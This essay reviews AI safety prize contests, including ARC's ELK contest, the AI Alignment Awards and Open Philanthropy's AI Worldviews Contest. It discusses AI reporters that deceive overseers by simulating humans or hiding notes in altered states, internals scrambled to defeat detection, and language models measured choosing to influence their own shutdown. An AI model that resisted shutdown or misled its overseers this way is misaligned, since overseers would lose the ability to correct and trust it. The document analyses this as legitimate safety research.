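The reader was responding to a researcher at the Center, who had said that the Center was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why no solution could exist. The researcher explained that the Center had strong intuitions that ELK ought to be solvable, and would probably keep working on the full problem until something showed that those intuitions were flawed or it had gone a long time without progress. This is a sensible approach for a research programme that believes a complete solution is within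 reach. The case for it is weaker if the main goal is to make the next generation of AI safer, because judges following this rule can reject a method that would have helped.

Christiano and colleagues had expected their method to avoid much of this kind of argument. They wrote that they very rarely faced a confusing philosophical question about whether a counterexample really defeated a strategy, because they worked only with strategies and counterexamples they believed they could make precise. The contest mostly bears this out, since the judges could usually say how an idea failed. The fuzzy calls they described in detail were about whether the failure was new and how much it assumed. Researchers looking for a solution can largely ignore those questions, but judges who have promised money for a new counterexample have to answer them.

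### A dispute about obfuscation

Another family of proposals produced the clearest disagreement over what counts as a realistic counterexample. A human simulator contains a model of how people reason, so its internal workings should help a second AI predict people's behaviour. Some entrants wanted to detect and penalise this usefulness. The Center replied that training could produce a human simulator with workings too scrambled for anyone to adapt to another task. It pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for rewriting a program so that its code reveals essentially nothing beyond what the program does. Proposals in this family received honourable mentions at most.

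One reader thought the scrambled simulator was unrealistic because known versions of the technique need enormous computation. The reader cited a 2017 attempt that needed 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to obfuscate a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true. By the same account, an obfuscated version of a standard encryption function would take about 272 years to run once.

A researcher at the Center replied that obfuscation, if possible at all, multiplies a program's running time only by a constant factor, while the contest let the breaker make the gap between the two reporters as large as they liked. If obfuscation makes a program a million times slower, but direct translation takes a billion times as long as simulating a person, the obfuscated simulator is still a thousand times faster than the direct translator. The researcher also thought the breaker would seldom need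 such strong obfuscation, because people already struggle to understand ordinary neural networks, and training one to be incomprehensible could quickly make it much harder to understand.

The reader accepted that the counterexample was good enough under the contest's rules but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice. The reader pointed out that training shapes each part of a network so that other parts can use its output, and that another network could presumably learn to use it too. The Center's researcher agreed with much of this. But the proposals also required that unscrambling the human simulator be easier for a second network than turning a direct translator into a human simulator.

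Neither side had any experiments with a scrambled reporter. Under the rules, a conceivable failure was enough to reject a proposal, so the judges could decide who got the money without settling whether a real network would behave this way.

### What became of the ideas

After the contest, one of the Center's researchers put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. Christiano had given about 50% a few months earlier, although the two figures may come from different people. The researcher thought the Center had mostly ruled out a simple trick as the solution but had not hit anything like a core obstruction. About a year after the contest, a reader who followed the work knew of no entry the Center had considered both new and incredibly promising.

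Some of the ideas did get further attention. Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal to ask the reporter for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that would alter one of the reporter's answers. For example, people could ask for a state in which the diamond is missing but the video looks the same, then question the reporter about that state without letting it keep any record of the request. A human simulator would judge by the video and report that the diamond is safe, and the people would know this is wrong. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that hides a note in the altered state with the answers to give when questioned. Another researcher later wrote a fuller account of the proposal, with possible extensions and further counterexamples.

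The Alignment Research Center moved its own work on ELK towards mathematics. It described the problem of formalising the presumption of independence, the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a reason to connect them, as central to its approach. The center wanted to state precisely when and how to reason this way.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a more basic difficulty, which is that a predictor may have no way to tell a good outcome from tampering that looks the same. In some sense such a predictor does not know which has happened, so even a perfect direct translator could not report it. The Center called this situation extremely weird and acknowledged that, on some definitions, it is not a failure of ELK.

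Nobody appears to have announced a worst-case solution since. In 2026 the Center is instead running its White-Box Estimation Challenge, on a much narrower problem.

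## The AI Alignment Awards: student screeners, expert judges and short essays

Like the Alignment Research Center, the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards set specific problems, but they had no list of counterexamples to test entries against. They asked for about 500 words on either of two questions, planned to have students read the entries first, and let a few researchers who had worked on those questions choose the winners. They offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry.

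### The two questions

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose developers train a cleaning robot in offices where the bin is always by the door. Taking rubbish to the bin and taking it to the door earn the same reward there, so the robot could learn either goal. If it learned to take rubbish to the door, then in an office with the bin in a corner it would still find and collect all the rubbish, but leave it by the door. Entrants could propose ways to prevent, detect or predict such failures, or describe new examples of them.

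The other question was the shutdown problem. Elliott Thornley, whose entry won the contest's largest prize, later split it into three requirements in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024): a machine should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. A machine that does nothing will never guard its off switch, but it is also useless. The last requirement makes the others hard because a machine that is good at pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay on.

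The organisers also accepted work on corrigibility, a broader property that Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015. A corrigible AI would also repair its shutdown button, let people modify it, and preserve these behaviours when it changed itself or built other AIs.

### Who read what

At launch, the organisers posted an old version of the official rules by mistake. A reader pointed out in the discussion under *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* that these rules allowed 1,000 words while the website said 500, and that their deadline was three months earlier than the organisers intended. The organisers replaced the rules, told people to trust the website, and later extended the deadline to 1 May 2023.

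The old version describes the original plan for scoring entries. About ten undergraduate and graduate students would mark every essay without knowing who wrote it. Essays that scored at least 85 would go to about five senior researchers, who would mark them blind on the same criteria and choose at least three winners for each question. Every essay that got past the students would earn at least $1,000, until these payments totaled $500,000.

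Under those criteria, an entrant with full marks for understanding the problem and admitting the proposal's limits needed only 35 of the other 50 points. Those 50 were for explaining how the proposal addressed the problem or otherwise advanced the field. None of the criteria directly covered whether the proposal would work. That was probably sensible, since students were to do the first marking and even the experts did not know what would work.

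At launch, the senior judges were Lauro Langosco, Richard Ngo, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, and the organisers said that students would screen entries only if a lot arrived. When the results came out, the organisers thanked four first-round judges (Thomas Larsen, David Udell, Peter Barnett and Langosco) and three second-round judges (Ngo, Soares and Wentworth). Langosco had therefore moved from the senior panel to the screening round. He counted as a student screener because he was a doctoral student at Cambridge, but he was also the first author of the paper on which the organisers had based the goal misgeneralisation question.

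The contest may not have needed screeners. At 500 words each, its 118 submissions would total 59,000 words, which a senior judge could read in four or five hours. Judging takes longer than reading, and some entrants attached much more material, but the first round probably still saved each expert only a few days' work. It also let more junior people reject entries before any of the three final judges had seen them.

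The organisers meant the 500 words as a first step, so that people could get feedback before spending a lot of time on formal work or experiments. They said they would often ask for a longer version of a promising idea. Most of the winners already had more than a short essay. Thane Ruthenis attached a mathematical framework, Paul de Font-Reaulx attached a research paper with an appendix, and one team won with a machine-learning paper describing 154 sets of test questions generated with language models.

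### What the judges paid for

The organisers awarded $66,000 in seven prizes and five $1,000 honourable mentions. If they kept the old rule that every essay reaching the second round earned at least $1,000, only 12 of the 118 essays got that far.

| Winner | Question | Prize | Judge who commented | Praise | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | $16,000 | Soares | Breaks the problem into assumptions and argues about which to weaken | Too long, and too little on what follows from weakening them |
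| Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | $11,000 | Soares | A compact impossibility result, useful for analysing proposals | None |
| Thane Ruthenis | Goal misgeneralisation | $11,000 | Wentworth | Unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem | Proposal not very promising |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goal misgeneralisation | $6,000 | Ngo | Several ideas that could be promising | Rough |
| Ethan Perez and three colleagues | Shutdown | $6,000 | Ngo | A start on automating tests of AI behaviour | The tests themselves are limited |
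| Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | $6,000 | Ngo | A step towards formalising an important case | Probably needs ways to read an AI's beliefs |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goal misgeneralisation | $5,000 | Wentworth | An interesting idea, new to him | Little technical development |

Six of the seven comments include a reservation. Nobody came close to the $100,000, and the organisers had warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy lists its grant for the contest as $75,000, a figure it updated in January 2024, six months after the results. Perez had advised the project, so the organisers divided his team's prize among his three co-authors.

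Ruthenis wrote the $11,000 proposal that Wentworth found unpromising, though Wentworth praised his understanding. Ruthenis argued that training can give an AI a goal that differs from the intended one but usually leads to it. For example, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and people came to love their children. He also suspected that each value an AI learns depends on those it already has, so nobody could predict its final values without following every step. He hoped an improved version of his framework would let developers calculate in advance how to set up training to get the values they want.

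He then gave two reasons why this might fail. The process could be too sensitive to chance for anyone to predict, and even a perfect method would settle only the machine's basic urges, which it might revise after something like moral reflection. Wentworth noted that Ruthenis recognised the weakness of his own proposal. Wentworth valued Ruthenis's understanding of a different part of the problem from those people usually understand best.

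De Font-Reaulx suggested that people can predict each other's preferences, even about things nobody has considered before, because values come in layers, with people wanting one thing because it leads to another. An AI that learned this structure might be able to predict human preferences too. Judging by his comments, Wentworth liked this idea more than Ruthenis's proposal, but it won less than half as much prize money. Wentworth was only one of three judges, and the organisers did not publish the scores. Still, a strong grasp of the problem seems to have counted for more than a promising new idea, which suits a contest meant partly to find future researchers.

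Thornley's entry was much more technical. Suppose a machine expects a 50% chance that people will press its shutdown button, and it can interfere to lower this to 10% or raise it to 90%. It will lower the chance if it would rather keep running and raise it if it would rather be shut down. Thornley proved that this happens under fairly weak conditions. Roughly, the more useful a machine is, the more situations there are in which it will try to control its own button.

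A machine that leaves the button alone must therefore break at least one of the conditions, and researchers can check whether each one is safe to break. Thornley chose completeness, which requires that for any two options the machine either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone torn between becoming a teacher and becoming a musician may stay torn even if one job offers an extra dollar, whereas someone exactly indifferent would take the job with the extra dollar. Decision theorists call this kind of persistent indecision a preferential gap. Thornley proposed training machines to have such a gap between any two futures in which people shut them down at different times. The machine would then not prefer a later shutdown just because it could get more done.

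Soares called Thornley's entry "a great start" and liked how it separated the assumptions and argued about which to weaken. But he wanted significantly more on what happens when a machine violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk. Completeness is one of those axioms, so Thornley's solution depends on the part Soares found underdeveloped.

### Thornley's idea after the contest

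The theorems went through academic review first, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* accepted Thornley's paper in April 2024. The paper has three theorems, one more than the entry. One shows that the more patient a machine is, the more it will give up now to control its button later. Thornley was more cautious about solutions in the paper, writing that, on a cursory look, none of the theorems' conditions is both clearly possible to break in a useful machine and clearly helpful to break.

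Thornley's entry had also proposed a training method, in which developers put a machine in the same environment many times and reward it for balancing its choices. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) later tested the method on simple agents that move around small grids, and published the results in a peer-reviewed machine-learning journal as *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Thornley, extended it to neural networks and a language model in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

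In their grids, an agent collects coins before it is shut down and can press a button to delay the shutdown. The researchers run it through the same grid many times and multiply its reward for each coin by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where i is the number of the current run, k is the number of run lengths available, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, and λ is 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent took the short one in both of its first two runs, the multiplier for taking it a third time is 0.9. For switching to the long one it is about 1.11. Since the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, it can balance them only by choosing at random.

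Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. They measured neutrality by how evenly the agent divides its choices between lengths, with 1 for an even split between two. On 200 grids not seen in training, neural networks trained with one standard algorithm scored 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 for neutrality, and those trained with another scored 0.75 and 0.77. These usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents with an ordinary reward. The language model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality on much simpler multiple-choice versions of the task.

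The researchers also tested language models in a setting unlike their training, where a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. According to their LessWrong summary, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training cut the average probability of a model doing this from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These are large reductions, but 0.30 is still worrying for a machine that people need to be able to switch off.

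The measure of usefulness has an obvious weakness. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before its normal shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets 4 every time. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both score full marks for usefulness. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that making the later coins more valuable can increase this loss without limit. The researchers had already acknowledged that counting coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of "useful". They argue that in the wider world, where outcomes are uncertain, a neutral agent would act as if it could not affect when it is shut down, and could still get plenty done. They have not yet tested this in a realistic environment.

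Thorstad also doubts the theorem shows that the problem is hard in the cases that matter most, where an AI is about to cause a catastrophe and people ask it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine that generally prefers to keep running might still shut down on request, either because it cares what people want or because it takes the request as a sign of danger. Thornley's theorem assumes that the machine cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad thinks a machine with some respect for human wishes would care about the tampering, at least after a request. Thornley worries because nobody yet knows how to make an AI that always does what people want. Thorstad accepts that this may be difficult, but thinks the difficulty falls far short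 of showing that an AI would ignore an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

Still, Thorstad could say exactly which assumption he rejected because Thornley had listed his assumptions, which is close to what Soares had praised. That part of the judge's comment has held up well, regardless of whether the solution works.

Ruthenis's framework does not seem to have led to a comparable series of papers. The entry by Perez and his colleagues has had some use. They found that language models trained on human feedback express a greater desire to avoid shutdown, and Thornley, another winner, cites their work as evidence that the problem is more than theoretical.

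### The argument over credentials

Readers had challenged the choice of judges as soon as the organisers announced it. One reader, Jan, skimmed the publication records of the four senior judges and counted only one first-author paper among them at a top machine-learning conference. He did not doubt that they were good researchers, but he worried that outsiders would see a community with hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend that could not find one senior machine-learning researcher to take its ideas seriously.

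Sam Bowman agreed. He expected the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small inner circle to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the judging was fair. He said the Inverse Scaling Prize, another contest he was helping with, had some of the same problems to a lesser degree.

Koen, a commenter who had published papers on corrigibility, also objected to the format. He found it strange to expect progress from 500-word essays that students would judge first. He considered it an essay contest and said that calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers.

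The organisers replied that they had chosen judges for their expertise on these two questions, which few people had thought about in depth. Langosco had led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares had led a foundational one on corrigibility. The organisers thought the panel was reasonably but not extremely well credentialed, and they were not mainly trying to attract established researchers. Jan was unconvinced, and guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react as he and Bowman had described.

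The results don't show whether Koen was right about appearances, because nobody seems to have surveyed his lab or any other. They do weaken the complaint about format. Koen himself said the contest looked less weird once the organisers had explained that the essays were only a first step, and several winners submitted serious technical work. The screeners also included a leading expert on one of the questions.

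The organisers' claim about expertise also seems fairly well supported, at least for the top prize. Reviewers at a philosophy journal accepted a paper built on the winning theorems, and a machine-learning journal published the first tests of the proposed solution. But those reviewers assessed individual papers and could not have known whether the judges missed a better entry among the 106 that won nothing.

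The charge of insularity is harder to dismiss. Koen believed that researchers had already solved most of the technical side of corrigibility, in papers with mathematical proofs, and that the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues had started a myth that the problem was extremely hard. Other readers doubted this, and one thought Koen's own solution worked for a toy problem but gave little insight into real systems. Still, an entrant who agreed with Koen would have had to convince a panel that included Soares. The two entries that Soares commented on both showed how hard the problem was, one by generalising his theorems and the other with a new impossibility result, and they won the largest prize and a share of the second largest. A fair panel might have made the same choices if the problem really is that hard, but someone who already believed it was hard would have been inclined to make them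 regardless.

An outside judge might have helped, and Koen volunteered to be one. The organisers asked about his background and said they would discuss his offer with their advisers. Four of the five advisers they had named at launch were the senior judges, and Koen is not on the final list of judges.

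## Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest: paying for a change of mind

Open Philanthropy took the idea for its contest from one with much larger prizes, which collapsed before anybody won. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. The fund's staff thought outsiders had not scrutinized those assumptions enough. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) said in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that their concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", or might deserve even more of their money, so a good answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

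### A price list for beliefs

The fund stated its estimates of three probabilities and said how far an entrant had to move each one.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
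| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own. He meant them as betting odds at which he would have been about equally willing to take either side.

The prize schedule was more favourable to sceptics than it looks. An argument could win $1.5 million by moving someone's probability of catastrophe from 15% to either 3% or 75%. Moving it to 3% means cutting the odds (the chance that catastrophe happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by a factor of about 5.7, while moving it to 75% means multiplying them by 17.

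Entrants who didn't change the fund's views that much could still win. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, and the same for a standard critique of its position. It also promised at least $50,000 each to the three most informative analyses and $15,000 each to at least three more, though it might award fewer of these if somebody won a larger prize. It therefore expected to spend at least $195,000 even if nobody changed its mind.

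Beckstead and colleagues admitted that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to recognise a mistake. They therefore planned a second panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about short-term events. The forecasting company Good Judgment would choose them, and they would review a selection of popular or nominated entries. If they thought the fund had wrongly passed over an entry for one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay its author at least $200,000, with a limit of one author per question. The superforecasters could not remove winners, so they could correct a mistake only when the fund had passed over a deserving entry.

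They could also correct it only for entries somebody had noticed. The fund did not plan to read everything and expected to rely partly on people it trusted to point out what deserved attention. One reader objected that about half the winners of Open Philanthropy's recent contest had attracted almost no votes or comments online, and might have lost if Open Philanthropy had not committed to reading every entry.

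Nuño Sempere, another reader, disliked the thresholds. He pointed out that two essays might each move the fund halfway, leaving it unclear who should be paid, although the rules did let the fund split a prize in such cases. An author who knew of evidence on both sides also had a reason to present only one side. He suggested paying in proportion to how far each essay moved the estimate. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts are worth much less than their size suggests. Suppose a funder divides its money evenly between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI. If an argument shifts the funder's estimate by one percentage point, the funder moves about 1% of its money to a use that is about 1% better. After a ten-point shift, it moves 10% of its money to a use about 10% better, which is worth about a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that this might be right about value,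 but still thought paying for information would distort entries less than paying for changed minds.

The most common complaint was that entrants did not know what would persuade the fund. Habryka, a reader who started writing a case for higher risk, said he felt stuck because he had probably read the same arguments as Beckstead and could not tell which underlying belief made them disagree. Another reader, nostalgebraist, said that Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of the reports Beckstead relied on, and that several reviewers had been quite critical. If those reviews had not changed anyone's mind, nostalgebraist saw little reason to think a new essay would. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, answered that he had published a reply to each review and that the reviews were more favourable than nostalgebraist implied.

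### From one funder to another

Nobody found out whether the price list worked. On 10 November 2022, while FTX was collapsing, the Future Fund's team resigned. In their letter, quoted by Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, they said the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead added a note to the contest announcement saying it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes. The deadline was still more than a month away, but people had already done much of the work.

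Eleven days after the resignations, Open Philanthropy promised a new competition in the same spirit, with less money and different judges (Schukraft, 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft later confirmed that essays written for the old competition could enter. One such essay came from a reader called porby, who had a part-time grant for AI safety work. He said he had written it in time he would otherwise have spent on unrelated business, and probably would not have written it without a prize or some other payment.

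Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, replaced the thresholds with the six fixed prizes and the weighting of 67% for belief change and 33% for clarity. They kept all the Future Fund's questions except the one about AGI by 2100. They dropped the superforecasters and drew the whole panel from Open Philanthropy's staff, including people who worked on global health and people who worked on long-term risks.

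They also kept the panellists' names secret so that entrants could not tailor their entries to one person's beliefs. This made it even harder to work out what would persuade the judges. Instead of Beckstead's single estimate, entrants had a range for each question and the advice that Open Philanthropy's published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views.

The panellists' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, which happen to be the two values for which the Future Fund had offered $500,000. Their estimates for catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. So colleagues who could talk to one another at work disagreed by more than the shifts for which the Future Fund had offered that prize. If years of shared reading and conversation had not brought them closer, a stranger's essay was unlikely to move them very far. The organisers also warned that they would find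 it harder to engage with anything over 5,000 words.

Open Philanthropy promised blind grading only for the first round. It encouraged authors to post their essays on public forums, so judges choosing the finalists and winners may well have known who wrote some of them. Manifund, a funding website, let authors sell investors a share of any prize they won, so the investors were in effect betting on what an anonymous panel would find persuasive.

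### Six sceptical winners

Schukraft announced in September 2023 that the authors of six of the 135 entries would share $225,000.

| Prize | Author | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Long-term interest rates are too low for financial markets to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years. |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden, uncontrollable jump in AI's abilities, because the human jump had causes that AI training lacks. |
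| $37,500 | David Wheaton | The chance that an AI will by default learn to fake good intentions during training is below 1%. |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | The record of comparable past events can supply a starting estimate of the chance that AI takes over or causes a catastrophe. |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | An AI that learns by imitating people probably does not threaten humanity's survival. |
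| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Estimates of AI risk fall once a model takes account of forecasters' uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe. |

At least one of these essays probably began with the Future Fund. On the day of that announcement, a reader called zdgroff, apparently Freitas-Groff, wrote that he was considering a project to gather historical comparisons for AI takeover. He already knew the standard objection that each side can keep finding comparisons that favour it.

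Only the interest-rate essay was mainly about when AGI would arrive. Ted Sanders, whose entry put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, had expected three winners for each question. He reread the rules and found no such guarantee, but said it would have been nice to know beforehand if the judges cared more about safety.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate, larger award of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for work outside the contest. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. The organisers had designed the tournament to encourage persuasion, but neither group changed the other's views much. Schukraft called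 the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. He also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute the previous December, though it had not specifically funded the tournament.

### Did the winners change the judges' minds?

Shortly after the announcement, Chris Leong, a reader, asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. He took the list of winners as a sign that it should now be less worried. Schukraft replied that the organisation did not hold a single view, and that even for the staff who had judged the contest, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He explained that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were.

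The remark is awkward for a contest that gave two-thirds of its marks for changing judges' beliefs. Schukraft did not say why the winning essays had mostly failed to persuade, and his explanation only partly accounts for their scepticism. The panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe ran from 5% to 50%, so an essay could challenge them by arguing for either a higher or a lower risk. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists several essays that argued the danger was high, and none of them won.

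The rules are a better explanation. The Future Fund had set a fixed bar for its largest prizes, whereas Open Philanthropy had promised six prizes regardless, so its judges had to rank the essays even if the best of them had changed their minds only slightly. The second criterion could also outweigh a small difference on the first. An essay with 3 points out of 10 for changing beliefs and 9 for clarity would score about 5.0 and beat an essay with 5 and 4, which would score about 4.7. This fits Schukraft's statement that judges sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

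The word "collectively" also allows for effects from individual essays. One essay might have considerably lowered a pessimist's estimate without changing the rest of the panel's. Others might have pointed to useful research, which the organisers had said would count, without changing anyone's estimate. A reader asked whether any of this had happened, and Schukraft did not answer in that discussion.

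So the judges may have followed their rules, but the prizes are poor evidence that the essays changed anyone's mind. The prizes may still have influenced readers. Zach Stein-Perlman read several winning essays quickly, thought little of them, and worried that people would add them to reading lists because of Open Philanthropy's status. Under the Future Fund's rules, essays that changed the judges' views this little would probably have shared only the smaller prizes, and Open Philanthropy paid about that much.

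### Should a funder judge its own critics?

The philosopher David Thorstad had asked the Future Fund to include some judges who were less worried about AI, and he made a similar request of Open Philanthropy. Both funders had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Thorstad said its members held strong and unusual views about AI, and judges with a wider range of perspectives would make the contest more credible.

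Schukraft shared some of his concern. He expected most entries to come from people who already thought like Open Philanthropy's staff, and he feared that judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. His team had considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted essays to update its own thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. He added that he was working on a separate project with people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about AI risk.

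A reader called Larks defended the decision more bluntly, saying that the contest existed to inform Open Philanthropy's work and that nobody could judge that better than Open Philanthropy. He argued that if it appointed a social conservative to the panel, for example, an entrant might win with arguments that appealed to her but did not persuade the funder. When Thorstad replied that social scientists increasingly see diverse perspectives as essential for avoiding groupthink, Larks said this was a reason to hire different staff and seek out different entrants, but not to change the judges.

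Thorstad then distinguished between arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling and arguments that are in fact compelling. He agreed that insiders were the best judges if the contest was meant to find the first kind. But he thought a like-minded group was poorly placed to find the second, and expected its contest to mostly confirm what the group already believed.

David Mathers, another participant, suggested that a funder could commit to acting on the judgement of a suitably diverse group instead of its own opinion. The objection that outsiders cannot report what changes the funder's mind would then miss the point, because the funder's opinion should not decide the outcome. Mathers also pressed Thorstad on what he would do in practice. Thorstad said a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally appoint one or two of its own people and fill the other seats with leading researchers,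 industry professionals and perhaps a few policymakers. It would allow at least six months for original research, would not discourage long papers, and would hide authors' names throughout. Mathers accepted the point.

Other readers were not persuaded. Thorstad told Nathan Young that outside judges would be more likely to find the truth, and Young answered that Open Philanthropy wanted specific changes to its plans. Leong thought that both kinds of contest were legitimate and that the funder could run the other kind later.

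Larks is right about measurement, since only panellists can report whether an essay changed their beliefs. But a funder wants to change its beliefs in the hope of making them more accurate, and the judges' reports cannot show whether that happened. The panel's wide range of estimates is some evidence against Thorstad's picture of a uniform group. Still, no panellist put the chance of catastrophe below about 5%, which is more than ten times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters were answering a different question, since they estimated only extinction and did not assume that AGI would arrive. Even so, a large group of careful forecasters seems to have held views that nobody on the panel shared.

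Open Philanthropy could have met both demands by keeping the Future Fund's arrangement. Its staff would have rewarded the entries that informed them, while a second panel with its own small budget looked for good arguments the staff had missed. The award to the Forecasting Research Institute shows that insiders could recognise a serious challenge from outside, but they already knew the institute well and funded it generously, so the award is weak evidence of how they would treat an unfamiliar critic.

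### Do interest rates show when AGI will arrive?

Many readers were surprised that the interest-rate essay had won a first prize. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had reasoned that transformative AI would make people either much richer or dead, and that anyone expecting either has less reason to save. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract their money, so real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, go up. A simple textbook formula shows the size of the effect:

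r ≈ ρ + δ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of death, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to shift spending between years. With 1% impatience, 2% growth, σ equal to 1 and no risk of death, the rate is 3%. Adding a 3% yearly chance of extinction would double the rate to 6%. With no risk of death but 10% growth, it would be 11%.

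Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year horizons were low when the essay appeared in January 2023. The essay therefore argues that if markets combine information well, as the efficient market hypothesis holds, transformative AI is unlikely in that period; otherwise, markets are badly underestimating its likelihood.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had run the AI Alignment Prize, wrote a rebuttal when the essay came out and said he would still defend that rebuttal almost word for word. The judges' high rating of the essay confused him, since he saw little in it beyond the observation that interest rates do not reflect the possibility of transformative AI. Another reader considered the essay all but refuted and thought a rebuttal deserved the prize instead. Mowshowitz regretted that he had never thought of entering his.

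Daniel Eth had the opposite complaint, that the essay's main claim was too obvious to deserve a prize. He argued that if markets expected AGI, shares in AI companies would already be far more expensive, and analysts would at least sometimes mention AGI as the reason. He wondered whether the judges had really believed that markets took AGI seriously before they read the essay, which is a good question to ask when the test is whether an essay changed their beliefs.

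Two readers partly defended the essay. Matthew Barnett credited it with checking a theory against precise predictions, which he thought worth doing even when the theory is obvious. Sanders called "refuted" too strong. He argued that investors lose money when they are wrong, so their doubts about AGI are at least some evidence, though not conclusive, as they had recently misjudged the value of the chipmaker Nvidia. He thought the behaviour of better-informed insiders also gave reason for doubt. A 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from ten years of a doubled world economy would be worth about $10 trillion, and AI companies were investing and hiring nowhere near that scale. But he and Eth were writing in 2023, and AI companies have attracted vastly more money since.

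Barnett also made the most damaging objection. People who learned that transformative AI was coming might save more, because they expected to live longer or feared missing a chance at enormous relative wealth, and more saving would push interest rates down. Another reader, Linch, pointed out that most critics had chosen the essay's second possibility, that markets are wrong, whereas Barnett's argument suggests that rates could be low even if markets are efficient and investors expect AGI soon.

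Other critics questioned whether anyone has a reason to correct the rates. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on early AGI ties up money until the investor is either dead or so wealthy that the winnings hardly matter, so a shrewd investor who expects AGI soon will just spend more now. In an appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow and colleagues had defended using real interest rates on the ground that these affect the price of every asset. A reader replied that traders earn money by correcting share prices, but nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide how much to spend.

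The essay clearly explains how AGI expectations might show up in markets, but these objections make it weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The explanation could justify good marks for clarifying concepts, but the contest gave twice as much weight to changing beliefs. That makes it harder to see how the essay earned a first prize, unless other entries changed beliefs even less.

### Averaging forecasts of catastrophe

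Readers also disputed the mathematics of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, for which Bates won a third prize. He broke the path to catastrophe into stages, took estimates for each from a survey, and combined the answers with a geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. When forecasters disagree widely about a fairly unlikely event, combining their odds this way usually gives a lower figure than an ordinary average.

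Stein-Perlman called the method doomed. He thought the essay's main result should have been the ordinary average of the probabilities, 9.7%. Sanders was also suspicious, because changing the averaging method seemed to lower the estimated risk without adding any information. He noted that a single answer of 0% would have reduced the whole estimate to 0%.

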